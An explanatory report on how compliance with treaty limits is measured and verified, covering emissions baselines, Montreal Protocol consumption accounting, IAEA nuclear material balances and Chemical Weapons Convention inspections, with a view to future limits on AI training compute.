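# Tracking compliance with agreed limits: baselines, performance data and their use for AI

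## Limits, baselines and verified figures

Many international agreements set a limit on a quantity. Governments have accepted caps on greenhouse gas emissions, ozone-depleting chemicals, oil output and whale catches, and most of them have promised to keep their nuclear material out of weapons. In each case, somebody has to produce a figure for what each country did, somebody else has to decide whether to believe it, and the parties have to agree on what to compare it with. Researchers have begun to work on the same problem for artificial intelligence, where the limit might apply to training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model) or to some score of what the model can do.

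A limit, or cap, is the most that a party may produce, use, emit or hold in a given period under an agreement. Actual performance is the amount measured or reported for that period. A baseline is the figure that actual performance is compared with. People who disagree about whether an agreement worked are often using different baselines.

### Two countries, three comparisons

Two imaginary countries sign the same climate agreement. Each emitted 100 units of greenhouse gas in the base year, the past year the agreement uses for comparison, and each accepts a limit of 90 for a later target year. Country A's economy is growing fast, and forecasters expect its emissions to reach 130 if the government does nothing new. In Country B, the old heavy industry is closing down for commercial reasons, and the forecast is 60. In the target year, A emits 95 and B emits 62.

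| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Base year | 100 | 100 |
| Limit | 90 | 90 |
| Forecast without the agreement | 130 | 60 |
| Actual emissions | 95 | 62 |
| Compared with the limit | 5 over | 28 under |
| Compared with the base year | 5 below | 38 below |
| Compared with the forecast | 35 below | 2 above |

Country A exceeded its limit by 5 but emitted 35 less than forecast. Country B is well within its limit without having done anything. An official who looks only at the limits will praise B and criticize A, but will do roughly the opposite if looking only at the forecasts. The base-year comparison is the least informative here, since it shows that emissions fell in both countries but doesn't explain why.

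The limit is the easiest of these figures to use, because it is stated in the agreement or follows from a number there by simple arithmetic. World Resources Institute's *Mitigation Goal Standard*, an accounting guide for governments with climate targets, gives the example of a country that emitted 900 million tonnes in 1990 and promised a 20 percent cut by 2020. Its limit is therefore 720 million tonnes, and it needs little more than its own emissions inventory to track its progress. In 2020 it emits 730 million tonnes. It has also sold emission credits for 10 million tonnes, which are added to its total, and used credits from elsewhere for 20 million, which are subtracted. This brings the total to 720 million and the country meets its goal, which shows that "actual performance" can depend partly on the accounting rules.

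A base-year baseline has the advantage of being measured. But the choice of year is negotiable, and a year of unusually high emissions makes every later cut look bigger. The World Resources Institute advises governments to avoid untypical years, and to average several years where emissions vary a lot. The target year needs similar care, because a target for a single year lets a country emit freely until shortly before it. Partly for that reason, the United Kingdom set its limits over five-year periods, beginning with 3,018 million tonnes for 2008 to 2012.

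The forecasts of 130 and 60 are counterfactual baselines, which estimate what would have happened without the agreement and can never be observed. The IPCC (2014), the United Nations panel that assesses climate research, calls baseline scenarios "counterfactual constructions" and says that they are not meant as predictions. The best-known kind is business as usual. CPUC's *Reference Sheet of Climate Adaptation Terms* (2023), for a workshop at California's utilities regulator, reproduces the panel's later definition of this as a scenario with no policies beyond those already in place, in which social and economic development follows recent trends. This differs slightly from a world without the agreement, because a forecast made after the agreement takes effect includes any policies the agreement has already prompted. Such a forecast will tend to understate the agreement's effect.

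Compliance is harder to assess when a government defines its limit in terms of a forecast. Suppose that Country A had promised to stay 30 percent below business as usual. With a forecast of 130, the limit is 91, and A misses it with 95. If A's ministry had forecast 140, the limit would have been 98, and A would have complied with the same 95. Recalculating the forecast as the economy changes removes some of this slack, but then nobody knows the limit in advance. For example, a recession that lowers the forecast to 110 lowers the limit to 77. The World Resources Institute considers these targets the hardest to assess, partly because outsiders can't easily tell whether a government has overestimated its baseline. It suggests that governments restate them as base-year targets or plain caps.

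### Compliance and effectiveness

Compliance is whether actual performance is within the limit. Effectiveness is how far the agreement changed performance from what it would have been without it. Raustiala (2000), in *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation*, argued that students of treaties pay too much attention to compliance, and that a high compliance rate may even indicate that a treaty does very little.

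Real cases like Country B are easy to find. For most of their history, the international whaling treaties set catch quotas at roughly what the whaling industry already wanted to catch. Compliance was nearly perfect, at least on paper, but whalers changed almost nothing. After the Soviet Union broke up, factories in its successor states closed and pollution fell, which put those states in what Raustiala calls "perfect, but coincidental, compliance" with many environmental treaties. The way treaties are made gives us reason to expect more such cases. A treaty binds only the states that consent to it, so the governments that must meet the limit also write it, and they can write one they are sure to meet.

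Raustiala illustrates Country A with examples from domestic law. Los Angeles violated American air-quality standards for decades, but the number of days on which its smog exceeded the limit fell from around 180 a year in the late 1980s to an estimated total of under 60 in 1999. Similarly, most drivers exceed speed limits but still drive more slowly than they would without them. Montana came close to testing this in the 1990s, when it replaced its daytime limit with a rule that drivers keep to a reasonable speed. In the first months, the share of motorists driving faster than 80 miles an hour rose from 2 percent to 5 percent, and most of the fast drivers came from other states. So the old limit had held back a small minority and made little difference to everyone else.

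Treaties rarely offer an experiment like that, so analysts usually rely on a reasoned guess about what would have happened without the treaty. Political scientists have tried to turn that guess into a formula. The figure of 35 for Country A also needs care, because A might have had a recession or the forecast might have been wrong. The gap between forecast and outcome measures effectiveness only if the forecast is reliable and nothing else caused the gap. Country B's overshoot of 2 is probably too small to mean anything.

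Raustiala's low opinion of compliance as a measure seems right for most pollution, where each tonne avoided does some good whether or not the country met its target. It fits less well where the level itself is the danger. If enough plutonium for a bomb has gone missing, the danger remains even if more would have gone missing without the treaty. And a government that holds back for the sake of a deal mostly wants to know whether its rivals are complying too.

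### Who measures, who reports and who checks

All of these comparisons depend on the figure for actual performance, which several parties help to produce and check. Their roles are clearest in the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear plants. A plant's operator measures the material there and keeps the records, and the state declares the figures to the agency. Inspectors then check that the reports agree with the records and take their own measurements. The process is looser for greenhouse gases. A government compiles a national inventory using methods set by the IPCC, and the World Resources Institute's standard makes the final check by an outside party optional.

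Verification means checking a party's report without having to trust that party. European Leadership Network's *The politics of nuclear disarmament verification* defines it more broadly as the process of using "available and collected data" to assess whether a state complies. The collected data make verification effective, since an audit of the available papers can establish only that they agree with one another. The IAEA describes a simple way to cheat in which someone removes nuclear material and leaves the accounts unchanged. Inspectors can then discover the loss only by measuring the containers themselves. In whaling, evidence later emerged that the Soviet Union had systematically falsified its catch data and may have gone far over its quotas, so the industry's nearly perfect compliance record was partly false.

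### False alarms and missed violations

Even an honest and independent measurement has a small error, so a check can accuse a party that kept within its limit (a false alarm) or pass one that broke it (a missed violation). Both errors are most likely near the limit. OIML's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a guide from the intergovernmental organisation for weights and measures, states that the chance of a wrong decision can reach 50 percent when the measured value equals the limit.

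Inspectors can change the reading at which they act, but making one error less likely makes the other more likely. OIML gives the example of a police radar with an uncertainty of 2 percent on a road with a limit of 100 kilometres an hour. If the police want to be 99.9 percent sure that a driver was speeding, they should write tickets only from a reading of 107. The range between 100 and 107, called a guard band, protects drivers who kept to the limit, but it also means that someone who really drives at 104 will usually not get a ticket. A regulator more worried about missing a violation puts the guard band on the other side, approving only readings well below the limit.

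The same arithmetic applies to Country A, where the limit is 90 units. Suppose the errors in inspectors' estimates of its emissions follow a normal distribution with a standard uncertainty of 3 units, so that about two thirds of the estimates fall within 3 units of the true value.

| Standard uncertainty | Inspectors object to readings above | False alarm, if true emissions are exactly 90 | Missed violation, if true emissions are 95 |
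|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 84 | 98% | under 0.1% |
| 3 | 90 | 50% | 5% |
| 3 | 97 | 1% | 75% |
| 1 | 92.3 | 1% | under 1% |

With the cruder instruments, no threshold both catches violations reliably and keeps false alarms rare. Inspectors who insist on a false alarm rate of 1 percent will fail to flag Country A three times out of four, and if A's government knows the threshold, it can plan to emit 95 from the start. Only the last row reduces both kinds of error, and it requires measurements three times as precise, at extra expense.

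The IAEA generally accepts a false alarm probability of about 1 percent, because its staff must investigate every discrepancy a test finds. This limit makes it less likely to detect a real loss where measurements are poor or the quantities very large. A treaty's members can use statistics to work out the consequences of each possible limit, but choosing one is what OIML calls a business or policy decision. The choice depends on whether the members would find it worse to accuse an innocent government or to overlook a guilty one.

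### Partial data and secret data

Inspectors seldom see everything, and the remedy depends on why. Sometimes the data are merely incomplete, because there are too many items to check or because a country has few instruments and a weak statistics office. More funding and better methods, especially random sampling, can help a lot in these cases.

The IAEA uses the formula n = N(1 − β^(1/D)), rounded up, to work out how many containers to check in a store of nuclear material. N is the number of identical containers, D is the number a cheat would have to empty to get a worthwhile amount, and β is the highest acceptable chance of missing the theft. If there are 100 containers and a cheat would have to empty at least 5, inspectors need to check 37 for a 90 percent chance of picking at least one emptied container, or 13 for an even chance. Thefts from fewer containers take more checks to detect,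 so if emptying one were enough for the cheat, a 90 percent chance would take 90 checks. The formula assumes that the inspectors recognise an emptied container when they test it and that they alone choose which ones to test.

That last assumption fails when the data are secret. The owner knows the figure but will not show it, for commercial or military reasons. The owner also decides what to withhold, so what inspectors can see is no longer a random sample. Inspectors learn nothing from 37 containers about a room they may not enter, and a more precise instrument would not change that. They need to negotiate access. At some plants that enrich uranium in centrifuges, whose design is sensitive, IAEA inspectors may enter the centrifuge halls at short notice to look around, take radiation readings and samples, and apply seals. This should let them notice if the plant is enriching uranium beyond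 the declared level, while protecting the technical details of the process.

Outsiders can find it hard to tell whether a government lacks a figure or is withholding it, because a government that would rather not show a figure can always claim that it never collected it.

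## Counting nuclear material and ozone-depleting chemicals, from 1972

Two of the oldest systems for checking limits need no forecasts. In nuclear safeguards, inspectors compare the material they find in a plant with the amount that should be there according to its accounts. Under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, officials compare a country's yearly figure with a percentage of its figure for a fixed base period. The arithmetic is mostly addition and subtraction. The difficulties are measurement error in the nuclear case, and the choice of base years and some countries' poor records in the ozone case.

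### Material unaccounted for

In 1972 the IAEA published the model agreement that it still uses with states that have renounced nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The agreement makes accounting the main safeguard and gives seals and cameras a supporting role. The agency divides each plant into areas and draws up a balance for each one, over a period that FDD (2017), a Washington think tank, puts at a year in most cases:

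MUF = (opening stock + inflows − outflows) − closing stock

MUF stands for "material unaccounted for". The part in brackets is the stock the plant should have according to its accounts, and the closing stock is the total that staff measure at the end of the period. If a plant starts with 500 kg, receives 8,000 kg and ships 7,900 kg, it should have 600 kg. If staff find 590 kg, the MUF is 10 kg.

Fuel assemblies come as separate items with serial numbers, so staff can count them and the MUF should be exactly zero. (Proposals to keep accounts of AI chips rely on the same feature.) Plutonium in solution or powder has to be weighed and sampled, and every measurement has some error. The MUF at such a plant is hardly ever zero, even when nobody has taken anything. It can also be negative, which would mean that the plant had gained plutonium from nowhere. If the errors in the four terms are independent,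 the standard error of the MUF is the square root of the sum of their squares:

σ(MUF) = √(σ²(opening) + σ²(inflows) + σ²(outflows) + σ²(closing))

Inspectors then need to know how large a loss would matter. The IAEA uses the "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive. It includes material that would be lost in manufacturing, so it differs from a critical mass. The agency also estimates how long a state would need to turn each material into the metal parts of a weapon.

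| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days |
| Highly enriched uranium metal | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| Oxides and other compounds of either | as above | 1–3 weeks |
| Either one in used reactor fuel | as above | 1–3 months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

These times assume that a state has already built its conversion plants, rehearsed the process with substitute materials and assembled the rest of the bomb. The agency bases its timeliness goals on them. Traditionally, the goals have been to detect a loss within a month for separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium, three months for used fuel and a year for low-enriched uranium. Even if the agency met its goal, a prepared state could finish converting plutonium metal before the month was up.

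Inspections at a plant therefore have two goals. The quantity goal requires inspectors to check enough to conclude that no significant quantity has gone missing over the whole balance period. The timeliness goal requires them to visit often enough to rule out a large sudden removal during the year. According to FDD, the agency gives more weight in practice to the quantity goal. That goal is hardest to meet at large plants.

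### Looking for 8 kg in 8,000

A reprocessing plant dissolves used reactor fuel and extracts the plutonium. If a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and the standard error of its yearly balance is 1 percent of that amount, the standard error is 80 kg, or ten times the significant quantity of 8 kg.

Suppose inspectors accept a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the MUF at a plant with no losses will exceed 1.645 standard errors 5 percent of the time, so the inspectors should investigate any MUF above that level, which is 132 kg at this plant. A thief who takes exactly 132 kg has an even chance of staying below the threshold, because measurement error is as likely to make the loss look smaller as larger. For a 95 percent chance of detection, the true loss must be another 1.645 standard errors above the threshold. The total of 3.29 standard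 errors, usually rounded to 3.3, is 263 kg at this plant, or about 33 significant quantities.

| True loss | In standard errors | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5% |
| 8 kg | 0.1 | 6% |
| 80 kg | 1 | 26% |
| 132 kg | 1.645 | 50% |
| 263 kg | 3.29 | 95% |

The loss of 8 kg of plutonium, enough for a bomb, raises the chance of an alarm only from 5 percent to 6 percent, so the test is almost useless for detecting it. At the 1 percent false alarm rate the IAEA generally prefers, the detectable loss rises to about 318 kg. To detect 8 kg with the original odds, the plant would need a standard error of 2.4 kg, or 0.03 percent of what it handles.

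The IAEA calls exploiting this "diversion into MUF". It distinguishes abrupt diversion, in which a state removes a significant quantity at once, from protracted diversion, in which it removes that quantity in small amounts over the balance period. At the plant above, a protracted diversion of 8 kg would average about 22 grams a day.

More frequent balances make abrupt losses easier to detect. In one month the plant handles 667 kg, and if the error is still 1 percent, inspectors can detect a loss of 22 kg with the same 95 percent chance. But a thief who takes two thirds of a kilogram each month shifts each monthly balance by only a tenth of a standard error. If the errors are random, they partly cancel when twelve balances are added up, and the detectable yearly loss falls to about 76 kg. A badly calibrated instrument, however, errs in the same direction every month, so its errors don't cancel.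 If the whole error were of this kind, the detectable yearly loss would go back up to 263 kg. Frequent stocktaking also interrupts production, which gives operators a reason to resist it.

Specialists already know about these problems. In a 1990 paper, Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology asked whether IAEA safeguards were effective at plants handling loose material. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded* calls that paper seminal. The Center's paper also warns the agency against putting "integrated safeguards" ahead of better accounting at declared plants. Under integrated safeguards, the agency may inspect some plants less intensively in a country where it has found no sign of undeclared nuclear material or activity. This approach makes some sense, because even perfect accounts of declared plutonium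 would reveal nothing about a secret plant. But the warning seems right for the reprocessing plant described above, because its accounts are weak and inspections do much to make up for that.

### What seals, cameras and inspections add

A thief who takes too little plutonium to stand out from the measurement error still has to get it out of the building. Cameras and radiation detectors at the exits can catch it, and their chance of doing so doesn't depend on the 80 kg. Inspectors also compare the plant with its design drawings, partly to find pipes and doors that the operator hasn't declared.

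Once inspectors have measured and sealed a container, they can rely on that measurement without repeating it as long as the seal is intact. This lets them concentrate on material that is still moving.

Inspections matter because an operator can falsify the accounts. The IAEA lists ways of doing so, such as overstating shipments and waste or understating receipts and production. An operator might also replace real fuel assemblies with dummies, or borrow material from another plant in the country until the inspectors have gone. To detect this, inspectors can take their own samples, measure radiation from individual items, compare one plant's shipments with the next plant's receipts, and visit several plants at the same time.

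These measures probably provide most of the assurance at a large reprocessing plant, though it is hard to say how much. The 95 percent chance of detecting a loss of 263 kg comes from a formula, but nobody can calculate in the same way the chance that a camera will catch somebody using a route the inspectors never thought of. Inspectors also cannot seal a pipe through which plutonium solution flows all day.

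The agency therefore states its yearly findings as conclusions without percentages. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* quotes several. India, Israel and Pakistan accept safeguards only on particular items, and the agency concluded that those items "remained in peaceful activities". For China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, its conclusion covered material in selected facilities and allowed for material that the governments had withdrawn from safeguards under the rules.

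### How the Montreal Protocol defines consumption

The negotiators of the Montreal Protocol had to decide what to count. The chemicals do their damage when they escape into the air, but a refrigerator may leak for twenty years and nobody can put a meter on each one. So they counted the chemicals as they came onto the market, where a fairly small number of factories and customs posts could keep records:

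Consumption = production + imports − exports

Each term is the chemical's weight in tonnes multiplied by its ozone-depleting potential, the damage it does per tonne relative to CFC-11. HCFC-22, a common refrigerant, has a potential of 0.055. A country that makes 1,000 tonnes of it, imports 200 and exports 700 has consumed 500 tonnes, which count as 27.5 tonnes after weighting. The weighting lets a government decide which chemicals within a group to cut first.

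The production figure excludes amounts that a country destroys and amounts that its factories use up as feedstock, the raw material for other chemicals. The feedstock exclusion is large. The UN Environment Programme's *Report of the Implementation Committee under the Non-Compliance Procedure* (2026) puts production for feedstock at 2.16 million tonnes in 2024, after growth since 2015. Feedstock is excluded on the assumption that it never reaches the air, which is true only to the extent that factories use it up.

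Officials can cross-check trade reports because one country's export is another's import. Exporting countries named the destination for 99 percent of the exports they reported for 2024, but importing countries named the source for only 72 percent of their imports. The treaty's secretariat sends the exporters' information to the destination countries, whose officials can look for shipments missing from their own records.

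For CFCs, the chemicals then common in refrigerators and spray cans, the 1987 treaty used 1986 as the base year for developed countries. That year was already over, so no government could change what its factories had produced. Developing countries with low consumption got a later start and a later baseline, the average of 1995 to 1997. Those years were still well in the future when the treaty was signed, but the treaty also capped the baseline at 0.3 kg per person, so a country could not raise its baseline by exceeding that amount. For HCFCs, the less damaging substitutes that followed, developing countries agreed in 2007 to use the average of 2009 and 2010.

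### The Kigali baselines

Industry then replaced many of these chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not harm the ozone layer but are strong greenhouse gases. In 2016 the parties met in Kigali and added HFCs to the treaty, weighting them by their warming effect in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. According to allAfrica's *Rwanda*, 176 of the treaty's 198 parties had ratified the Kigali Amendment by mid-November 2026.

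Under the Kigali Amendment, a country's baseline is its average HFC consumption over a set period plus a share of its older HCFC baseline, both measured in carbon dioxide equivalent. For most developed countries, the period is 2011 to 2013 and the share is 15 percent, according to the treaty text in the UK government's *Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol* (2024). For developing countries, the period is later and the share is 65 percent, according to a UNEP fact sheet.

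| | HFC average for | Share of HCFC baseline added | First limit, as share of the baseline | Final limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most developed countries | 2011–2013 | 15% | 90% from 2019 | 15% from 2036 |
| Most developing countries | 2020–2022 | 65% | 100% from 2024 | 20% from 2045 |
| Ten hot countries, including India and Saudi Arabia | 2024–2026 | 65% | 100% from 2028 | 15% from 2047 |

The added share lets countries replace HCFCs with HFCs as the HCFC limits tighten. It also means a "freeze" at the baseline can set a limit well above what a country consumes. A developing country that averaged 100 units of HFCs and had an HCFC baseline of 80 gets a limit of 152.

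China is the most important case. The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, reports in *China’s emissions of climate-harming refrigerants now more than a fifth* that China consumed 769.4 million tonnes of HFCs in 2023. That was 85 percent of its cap, which implies a cap of about 905 million tonnes. Even after the 10 percent cut due in 2029, China could consume 45 million tonnes more than it did in 2023. According to the EIA, 82 percent of the national plans made under the amendment so far allow HFC consumption to grow until at least 2029, and a country can follow such a plan and comply fully.

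### The reward for a high baseline

If a baseline is calculated from future years, governments and companies have a reason to produce or import more during those years. Suppose that a developing country in the main group consumed one extra tonne in each of 2020, 2021 and 2022, so its baseline rose by one tonne. Its annual limit is then higher by one tonne from 2024 to 2028, 0.9 tonnes from 2029 to 2034, 0.7 tonnes from 2035 to 2039 and 0.5 tonnes from 2040 to 2044. By consuming three extra tonnes, the country has gained the right to consume 16.4 more by the end of 2044, and 0.2 tonnes more each year after that.

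The Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026), a draft briefing by the treaty's permanent staff, reports that HFC production and consumption in developing countries peaked in 2022 and fell in 2023. It calls this "a significant achievement" because the fall came before any limit applied. But 2022 was also the last baseline year for most of these countries, and we would expect a peak that year if importers had stocked up while imports still counted toward the baseline.

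The totals don't show which reading is right. HFC consumption was growing by 10 to 15 percent a year around 2016, so ordinary growth could explain high figures in the baseline years. The pandemic, however, left some countries with unusually low baselines, which is why the parties have put off judging Saint Lucia's compliance. Data on warehouse stocks would help, as would the figures for India and the other hot countries, whose baseline years end this month. If their consumption drops sharply in 2027, a year before their freeze, stockpiling will look more likely.

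A practical reason for choosing future baseline years was that many developing countries had no reliable HFC figures for the past. But some of them had poor figures for the baseline years too. Mali told UNEP's committee that its import licensing system had not been fully working between 2020 and 2022.

### Compliance and missing data

Official figures show high compliance. The Ozone Secretariat said in November 2026 that countries had phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances. Its draft briefing reports that every developed party except one met its first HFC targets, as did almost all developing countries whose limits have begun. In the latest data that UNEP's committee had in July 2026, developing countries' HCFC consumption had fallen to 35.9 percent of the baseline, approaching the 2025 target of 32.5 percent.

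EIA (2025) found that HFC consumption was above the baseline in 14 of the 122 countries with usable data. Many such cases end with a change to the figures. By July 2026, six countries that had appeared to exceed their limits had submitted corrected consumption data, and Bosnia and Herzegovina and Morocco had obtained revised baselines that put them back in compliance. Zambia first reported 857,857 tonnes against a limit of 699,513, then found that its officials had counted some refrigerant blends twice, once as blends and once as ingredients. This mistake is easy to make, and Zambia checked its new figures against customs records. Still, a country has much more reason to look for errors, especially ones that lower its total, when it is over its limit than when it is comfortably within it.

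The parties have tried to make baselines harder to rewrite. A government that wants a new one must say which years are wrong and why, and must supply evidence such as invoices, customs papers or surveys. The Implementation Committee, a group of ten parties that examines possible violations, had five requests before it in July 2026:

| Country | Change requested | Committee's response |
|---|---|---|
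| Armenia | 56% higher baseline | Wait for an outside verification, due in 2027 |
| Somalia | 172% higher figure for 2022 | Send more evidence |
| Mali | 273.5% higher baseline | Send more evidence |
| Belize | 67% lower baseline | Sent to the parties for approval |
| South Africa | Not stated | Deferred |

Belize had used the wrong unit conversions and produced licences and invoices to prove it. It was the only one of the first four asking for a tighter limit, which must have made its request easier to believe. Mali's only evidence was signed declarations from importers. It had reported consumption of 1,773,126 tonnes for 2024 against a limit of 399,935, and it would have been almost 20 percent over even with the baseline it asked for. Somalia's difficulty was partly secrecy, because its intelligence agency keeps the records of imported chemicals. The committee offered to treat any such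 papers as confidential.

When a country doesn't report its annual figure, the parties treat the missing report as a violation and do not estimate the figure themselves. Reports are due by 30 September of the following year, and 170 of the 198 parties met that date for their 2024 data. By the end of October 2025, 194 had reported. In *Decision XXXVII/8*, the parties named the other four, Armenia, the Comoros, Iceland and São Tomé and Príncipe, as non-compliant until their data arrived. All but Armenia have since reported, and their figures were within the limits.

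The secretariat and the committee also follow up on smaller gaps. When eight parties left blank cells in their forms for 2024, the secretariat asked what the blanks meant, and all eight confirmed that they meant zero. Six countries that had recently ratified the Kigali Amendment, including Saudi Arabia, had missed the deadline for their baseline data, so nobody could yet calculate their limits. The committee urged them to report the data, and it put them on the agenda for its next meeting.

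The procedure relies on help and persuasion before punishment. A country over its limit submits a plan for getting back under it, often with money and advice from the treaty's fund. The committee can reject a plan that is too slow. Saint Vincent and the Grenadines first proposed to return to compliance by 2035, then changed the date to 2027 after the committee objected.

The parties have gone further only against North Korea. It exceeded the HCFC limits in its own recovery plan in 2021 and 2023 and went over its limit again in 2024. In November 2025, the other parties suspended trade in HCFCs with it. North Korea blames United Nations sanctions, which have cut off the technical aid it says its plan depended on. The suspension may not change much, since no party had reported exporting HCFCs to North Korea after 2021.

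The evidence against North Korea consisted of its own reported figures. The Montreal Protocol has no equivalent of the IAEA's inspectors. The committee may gather information inside a country if invited, but a secretariat official told its members in July 2026 that, as far as he knew, it had never done so. The procedure would therefore be unlikely to catch a government that underreported its production. It took air measurements to reveal that somebody was making CFC-11 without reporting it.

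## Inspection that protects commercial and military secrets, from 1993

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which governments began signing in 1993, has inspectors, unlike the Montreal Protocol. It bans chemical weapons, so the limit is zero, and 193 states have joined. But ordinary chemical plants make and use many of the same ingredients, and their owners have legitimate reasons to keep their recipes and customers secret. Military bases have secrets too. An inspector who wanted to be certain that a building contained no nerve agent would have to look at everything in it, including much that has nothing to do with the treaty.

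To protect secrets, the negotiators let the inspected side conceal things, sometimes by physically covering them, provided it made a serious effort to show by other means that it was complying.

### Declarations and routine inspections

The treaty lists the main chemicals of concern in three schedules. Schedule 1 covers nerve agents and other substances with almost no peaceful use, while Schedules 2 and 3 cover chemicals with more commercial uses. Companies and laboratories report what they do with these chemicals to their own government, which passes the information to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. According to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*, each year's figures are due within 90 days of the end of that year. Governments also declare planned activities at least 90 days before the year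 begins for Schedule 1 and 60 days before for the other two.

OPCW inspectors then visit declared plants to check the declarations, and officials from the host country go with them. India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention tells these escorts to protect the plant's confidential information and to clear up any doubts that arise during the inspection, two duties that could conflict.

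Unlike the IAEA, the OPCW doesn't publish a yearly conclusion about each state. Trapp and Tang (2021), in *Enhancing the Management and Enforcement of Compliance*, explain that the treaty expects members to make their own assessments, using data the OPCW has collected and verified. This makes secrets harder to protect, because each state's declarations go to every other member, and some of those members are its commercial or military rivals.

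The treaty therefore has a separate annex on secrecy, the OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*. Under it, staff may ask only for the minimum information they need, and a state can make information about itself confidential by designating it so. As far as possible, the OPCW stores data in a form that doesn't directly identify the plant. Photographs and plans needed only for inspecting one plant can be kept locked up there. Inspectors may not record things they happen to see that are unrelated to compliance, and their reports may contain only facts relevant to it. Staff sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after they leave.

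The annex is weaker on what happens after a leak. The director-general must discipline the staff responsible and can waive their immunity from prosecution in serious cases, but the organisation accepts no liability. A company whose process leaked to a competitor would probably struggle to get compensation.

### Challenge inspections and managed access

Routine inspections cover only what states have declared. If a member suspects that another is hiding something, it can request a challenge inspection anywhere on that state's territory, and the accused state has no right to refuse. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours.

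The treaty's timetable, which the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* reproduces, is very detailed. For an undeclared site, the latest permitted times are as follows:

| Hours from the inspectors' arrival in the country | Step |
|---|---|
| 12 hours before | The OPCW tells the state which site it will inspect |
| 12 hours after | The state starts recording vehicles that leave the site |
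| 24 hours after | The state accepts the proposed boundary of the site or suggests another |
| 36 hours after | The inspectors reach the boundary and start watching the exits |
| 108 hours after | The inspectors go inside |

A state that used all the time allowed would have five days between learning the location and letting anyone in. For the first 24 hours, nobody would have to record what left the site. Even after the inspectors arrive, they may not search people or private cars leaving the site. They can, however, take air, soil and waste-water samples just outside the boundary as soon as they get there. These samples are useful because chemical residues are harder to remove than drums. The inspection lasts at most 84 hours unless the inspected state agrees to extend it.

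Inside the site, inspectors work under rules called managed access. They negotiate with the state over what they may see, and the state must allow as much access as it can. Staff may clear papers from offices, cover equipment and log off computers. They may limit chemical analysis to whether listed chemicals are present, or ask the inspectors to pick a certain number of buildings at random to inspect. In exceptional cases, they may admit only one inspector to part of the site. If the state withholds something, it must make "every reasonable effort" to show that the hidden object or room is unrelated to the suspected violation. For example, it might lift part of a cover or let inspectors look in from the doorway.

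British officials tested these methods at their own government's sites. *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002) reports that they found no building too sensitive for some kind of access, given careful preparation. The trials also showed that hosts could be too helpful, which made inspectors suspect they were being led. At least seven other countries had held trials by then, but all with teams of about ten people. Experts at Tucker's workshop discussed an imaginary inspection of a 700-acre chemical complex, which needed a team of 30.

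These trials are good evidence that a government can let inspectors in without losing its secrets. They are much weaker evidence about whether the inspectors would catch a government that was really hiding a weapons programme and had five days to prepare.

### Why nobody has used them

In OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025), the director-general reported that no state had requested a challenge inspection since the treaty took effect in 1997. States made no request even when they suspected violations. In the treaty's early years, for example, the United States repeatedly accused Iran of violating it but never asked for an inspection.

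Trapp and Tang suggest that the main obstacle is political, because requesting a challenge inspection amounts to an open accusation. Some governments have described the procedure as a last resort. OPCW members also prefer to decide by consensus, and a finding of non-compliance could lead to sanctions. Tucker adds that the accuser may have to protect its intelligence sources and might face a challenge inspection in return. A failed inspection would also be embarrassing, and Tucker thinks even a successful one is more likely to turn up suspicious discrepancies than shells full of nerve agent.

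Inspectors might also have trouble reaching a site. By the end of May 2025, 51 states had still not told the OPCW where an inspection team could enter the country, and 107 had given it no information about radio frequencies.

Syria shows what can happen when nobody uses the procedure. It joined the treaty in 2013, during its civil war, and the OPCW verified the destruction of the weapons Syria declared. Other governments doubted that the declaration was complete, and new reports of chemical attacks soon followed. The OPCW's director-general negotiated special missions, rather than a challenge inspection, with the Syrian government, which never cooperated enough to settle the matter. OPCW (2026) reports that its staff spent more than 11 years trying to clarify the gaps, and consistently found the declaration neither accurate nor complete.

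After Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, the new government let inspectors in. Syria had declared 26 sites, but the United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria's Chemical Weapons* reports that more than 100 others may have been involved in the chemical weapons programme. In June 2026, according to the Syrian Network for Human Rights (SNHR), the new authorities added facilities, munitions and storage sites to the declaration, confirming the inspectors' long-held view that it was incomplete.

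In March 2026, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom moved a step closer to a challenge inspection by formally requesting clarification from Russia through the Executive Council, according to OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026). Trapp and Tang had found no such request as of 2021. Russia responded within eight days, but evidently not everyone was satisfied, because France wrote to the Council again in May. In the UK government's *Statement to the 111th Session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*, a British representative demanded a comprehensive answer from Russia. The same passage mentions epibatidine, a toxin found in certain frogs, which the director-general had confirmed falls under the treaty.

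The possibility of a challenge inspection may have deterred some violations, though nobody can measure that. Such deterrence depends on governments believing that someone would request an inspection, and after almost thirty years they have little reason to believe this.

### Revealing less than the whole record

Managed access relies on several techniques that are useful well beyond chemical weapons. The simplest is aggregation, in which a government reports a national total in place of each company's figure. States do this with part of their chemical declarations and with confidential company data in their greenhouse gas inventories. Aggregation works badly when there are few companies. If a country has only two producers, each can subtract its own output from the total to learn the other's. A total can also hide one company's violation when the others comply.

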